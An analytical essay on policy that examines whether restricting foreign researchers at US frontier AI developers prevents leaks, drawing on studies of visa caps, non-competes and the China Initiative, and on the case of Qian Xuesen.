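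The number of senior researchers leaving the US for China may have risen recently. InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026), a Greek news report, cites recruitment agencies that counted more than 30 such moves in the year to April 2026, up from fewer than ten the year before. Those who moved include Wu Yonghui, who went from Google DeepMind to ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, who went from OpenAI to Tencent. The researchers gave good pay, quick use of AI in Chinese industry and strict US immigration rules as reasons. The agencies' count is less reliable than a tracked sample because recruiters benefit when the job market looks active. Still, the named cases show that people move directly from frontier developers to large Chinese competitors.

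The clearer change is in who comes to the United States at all. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the share of China-educated NeurIPS authors who work in China rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025. It cites better jobs at home and tighter US visa rules as reasons. InfoCom reports that the share of Tsinghua University engineers applying to American institutions fell from 50 percent before 2020 to 20 percent in 2026. IANS notes that the conference data may not yet reflect the newest restrictions, because many of the authors chose where to study or work years ago.

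China's leading developers also need American experience less than they once did. The Hoover Institution (2026) found that more than half of the 356 researchers credited on seven papers by the Chinese developer DeepSeek had never worked or studied outside China. An earlier analysis by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found that about a quarter of DeepSeek's researchers had some US experience and that most of those had returned to China. A ban on foreign staff at American companies would therefore not have stopped DeepSeek from recruiting most of its team. These figures do not show that most Chinese researchers leave America, since anyone DeepSeek employs in China has either left or never gone.

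### How companies and researchers respond

Researchers have studied restrictions on skilled workers for decades, mostly outside AI. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2024) examines what US multinationals did when the annual cap on new H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. Glennon combined visa records with data on the companies' foreign operations, and compared companies that relied heavily on H-1B workers with those that did not.

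Companies that relied on the visas hired more people at their foreign offices, particularly in Canada, India and China. Those best placed to move work abroad hired 0.9 employees there for every visa rejection, while the typical company hired fewer.

Frontier developers probably resemble the companies that responded most strongly to visa limits, since they are rich and many already have offices in several countries. But an engineer who works in Toronto because she couldn't get a US visa still works for the same employer. Glennon's result is good evidence that visa limits move jobs and know-how out of the country, but not that they cause secrets to leave the company. It also does not cover a restriction like the June 2026 order to Anthropic, which applied to foreign persons everywhere.

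The China Initiative put pressure on researchers who were already in the United States. The Justice Department launched it in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Prosecutors also charged some academics with failing to tell American grant agencies about Chinese posts or funding, and several of those cases failed. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A month later the department ended the programme, partly because it had created an impression of bias.

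For *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. About 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Respondents who felt afraid or unwelcome were more likely to intend to leave, even after the researchers controlled for their experience of everyday insults.

Xie and colleagues warn that their survey probably exaggerates the harm, because respondents volunteered and may have wanted to give the expected answers. The survey also had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effects of the Initiative from those of the pandemic or China's growing appeal. Xie and colleagues describe the number of scientists who had returned as very small relative to the whole group. That fits with Sheehan and Zhuang's stay rate, and suggests that fear leads scientists to change their plans more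 often than it leads them to move. Frightened scientists who stay can still avoid certain projects or advise students in China not to come, and neither response appears in a count of departures.

Non-compete clauses restrict movement between employers, whatever a person's nationality. Michigan had long refused to enforce them, but in 1985 its legislature repealed the law that barred enforcement, apparently by accident, while reforming its antitrust rules. The repeal was therefore probably not a response to anything inventors or employers were already doing. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) used patent records to compare how often inventors changed employers before and after the repeal, both in Michigan and in states where the law had not changed.

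After Michigan began enforcing non-competes, its inventors changed employers about 8 percent less often than they otherwise would have. Marx and colleagues found a sharper drop among inventors with company-specific skills and those in narrow technical fields. Many people at frontier developers fit these descriptions. A legal restriction can therefore keep knowledge with an employer. But enforcement also pushed some inventors, especially those who collaborated most and whose work had the most impact, to leave Michigan for states that do not enforce non-competes.

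Knowledge can also travel back to a place that someone has left. Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006), in *Gone but Not Forgotten*, tracked citations to the patents of inventors who had moved between cities. Inventors in the mover's old city cited the new work about 50 percent more than they would have if the mover had never lived there, apparently because old colleagues and friends kept following the mover's work.

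When a researcher moves from Beijing to San Francisco, people in Beijing may learn more about work in San Francisco, and when the researcher goes home, people in San Francisco may follow Chinese work more closely. Li Yaqi, a researcher in Singapore interviewed in CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*, calls this "brain circulation" and argues that it has kept the two countries "legible" to each other.

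Like the study of semiconductor engineers, this one relies on public patents, so it cannot show whether movers pass on secrets. This also limits what AI developers can learn from the Michigan data, which includes inventors only when they patent something. Frontier developers often keep training methods secret, and patent citations would not show an engineer taking such a method to a rival.

### Why a high stay rate may not be enough

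The case for restriction can hold even if most foreign researchers neither leave nor spy, because a few people may know something so valuable that their departure matters more than everyone else's loyalty. Suppose ten researchers each have a 10 percent chance of moving to China within six years, the rate in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, and decide independently. The chance that at least one of them moves is then about 65 percent. A 90 percent retention rate is excellent for a university department, but it may be too low to protect a secret that ten people share.

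This calculation overstates the danger in some ways, because many of the researchers in the sample were students or academics with no company secrets, and someone who moves to China can still honour a confidentiality agreement. But it leaves out leaks from people who stay. Ten departures are also too few to give a precise rate for any one company.

A leak is also harder to recover from than a mistaken rejection, because a company can hire again but cannot undo the leak. Even Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the June order, accept that a model with strong hacking abilities could give a hostile actor real advantages against financial systems and infrastructure if its safeguards failed.

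The studies above cannot establish how often such a loss would occur, because they measure average behaviour among thousands of inventors or companies, and the concern here is rare events at perhaps half a dozen AI developers. Even if restrictions push many ordinary jobs abroad, they could still be wise when applied to the few people who can copy model weights. Nor would evidence of little average harm prove that restrictions are worthwhile.

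### What a company loses by turning people away

Developers in the United States recruit from a field where most people come from abroad. The 2025 conference figures suggest that only about a third of NeurIPS authors working in the United States took their first degree there. A rule against foreign persons would not exclude those who have become citizens or permanent residents, but it would exclude much of the next generation, since new foreign graduates usually start on visas.

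If those graduates go to a Chinese or European competitor, the American company loses their work and the competitor gains it. In testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, Glennon extended the argument to the whole economy, saying that restrictive immigration laws send jobs, start-ups, investment and innovation to other countries. More spending, for instance on domestic training, could replace some of what is lost. But Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, sees little evidence of additional investment at scale and warns of "capacity erosion".

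The effect on safety depends on which jobs are closed to foreign staff. A company that bars them from sensitive tests may lose the colleague best able to notice that a test is flawed. Protective knowledge would also spread more slowly between countries, although researchers could still publish it. CSET found that leading US researchers of every background collaborated more with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country, so restrictions on staff would cut off only some of the contact between US and Chinese researchers.

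The claim that restrictions make foreign rivals stronger is harder to support. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the June order and promoted it as free of borders. The order may have won Z.ai some customers, but the model must have been in training for months, so the order cannot have helped to build it. Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that American chip controls pushed China to develop cheaper models of its own. Chinese companies had strong reasons to do that anyway, and nobody can observe how fast they would have progressed without the controls.

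No one has counted the AI researchers who left because of a restriction and tracked what they went on to build. Such a record would be the best evidence that excluded people strengthen a rival. Without it, advocates of openness often cite Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who left the United States in 1955.

### The rocket scientist whom America deported

Qian Xuesen came from China to MIT in 1935 and moved to Caltech, where he helped found what became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He held a security clearance during the Second World War and went to Germany in 1945 with an American mission to study Nazi rocket research. In 1949 he applied for US citizenship.

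The following year the Federal Bureau of Investigation accused him of having been a Communist in the 1930s, and the government withdrew his clearance. Qian denied the accusation and decided to go back to China. Officials searched his luggage for secret papers, detained him for about two weeks and started deportation proceedings. But they also refused to let him leave, because of what he knew. He lived under restrictions in California for five years, until the United States released him in 1955 during talks with China that also concerned American prisoners.

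Dan Kimball, who was Under Secretary of the Navy when Qian was arrested, later called Qian's deportation "the stupidest thing this country ever did". In China, Qian became the first head of the country's missile research academy. China launched its first ballistic missile in 1960, tested a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and put a satellite in orbit in 1970.

The obvious reading of the case supports openness. Nobody charged Qian with espionage, and he had been trying to become an American. The government's suspicion turned a man who apparently meant to stay into the leader of a rival's weapons programme. The five-year delay before he left made his knowledge of American projects out of date, but he kept the general skill that China needed most.

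The case also supports part of the argument for restriction. One person made a difference that nobody would have predicted from average stay rates, and he had gained much of his expertise in American laboratories. If the United States had kept him out of military research from the beginning, he would have had less knowledge to take with him. But the country would also have lost 15 years of his work, including his contribution to the war effort.

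Qian's importance is easy to exaggerate, though. China's first ballistic missile was a copy of a Soviet design, and Soviet engineers helped with the programme until 1960. China would very likely have built missiles without him, perhaps several years later. His case also cannot show how often exclusion backfires, because it is famous for its outcome. Other Chinese scientists stayed in America during the same period and had quiet careers, and some who returned to China achieved much less than he did.

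### Restricting people before or after they learn a secret

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Refusing someone access to a secret keeps it from them, but revoking access after they have learned it protects only information that comes later. American officials did harm twice in Qian's case, first by giving him years of sensitive work and then by making it impossible for him to continue.

| When the restriction starts | What it keeps in | What it may push out |
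|---|---|---|
| Before hiring | Everything the researcher would have learned at the company | Their existing skill and future discoveries |
| Before a sensitive project | The project's secrets | What they know from other work, if they resign over it |
| After they know the secret | Only later secrets | The secret, along with the skill to use it |
| After they resign, through a non-compete | Recent secrets, until they go out of date | Researchers who move somewhere the clause has no force |

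A government can prevent what the last column describes by forbidding people to leave, as the United States did with Qian and as China reportedly does with some AI staff by requiring approval for travel. A company has no such power, so if it suddenly excludes experienced foreign researchers, it damages their goodwill just when it has to rely on it.

A restriction that starts before a sensitive project costs much less, but nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether it is worthwhile. Suppose a developer keeps 20 foreign researchers off a project, and each would have added $10 million a year more than their replacement. The restriction then costs $200 million a year. To pay for itself, it must reduce the yearly chance of a leak by at least 4 percentage points if a leak would cost $5 billion, or by at least 0.4 points if a leak would cost $50 billion.

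These figures are invented and include only the company's losses. A leak of hazardous knowledge could harm the public far more than the company, and a leak of protective knowledge might even benefit the public. The restriction prevents much less loss where two-person approval already removes most of the risk to model weights, but it still costs $200 million.

A company can avoid the worst outcome by telling a recruit, before she accepts the job, that her visa status rules out certain projects. She can then choose to go elsewhere before she learns anything secret. A sudden government order takes that choice away from both her and the company.
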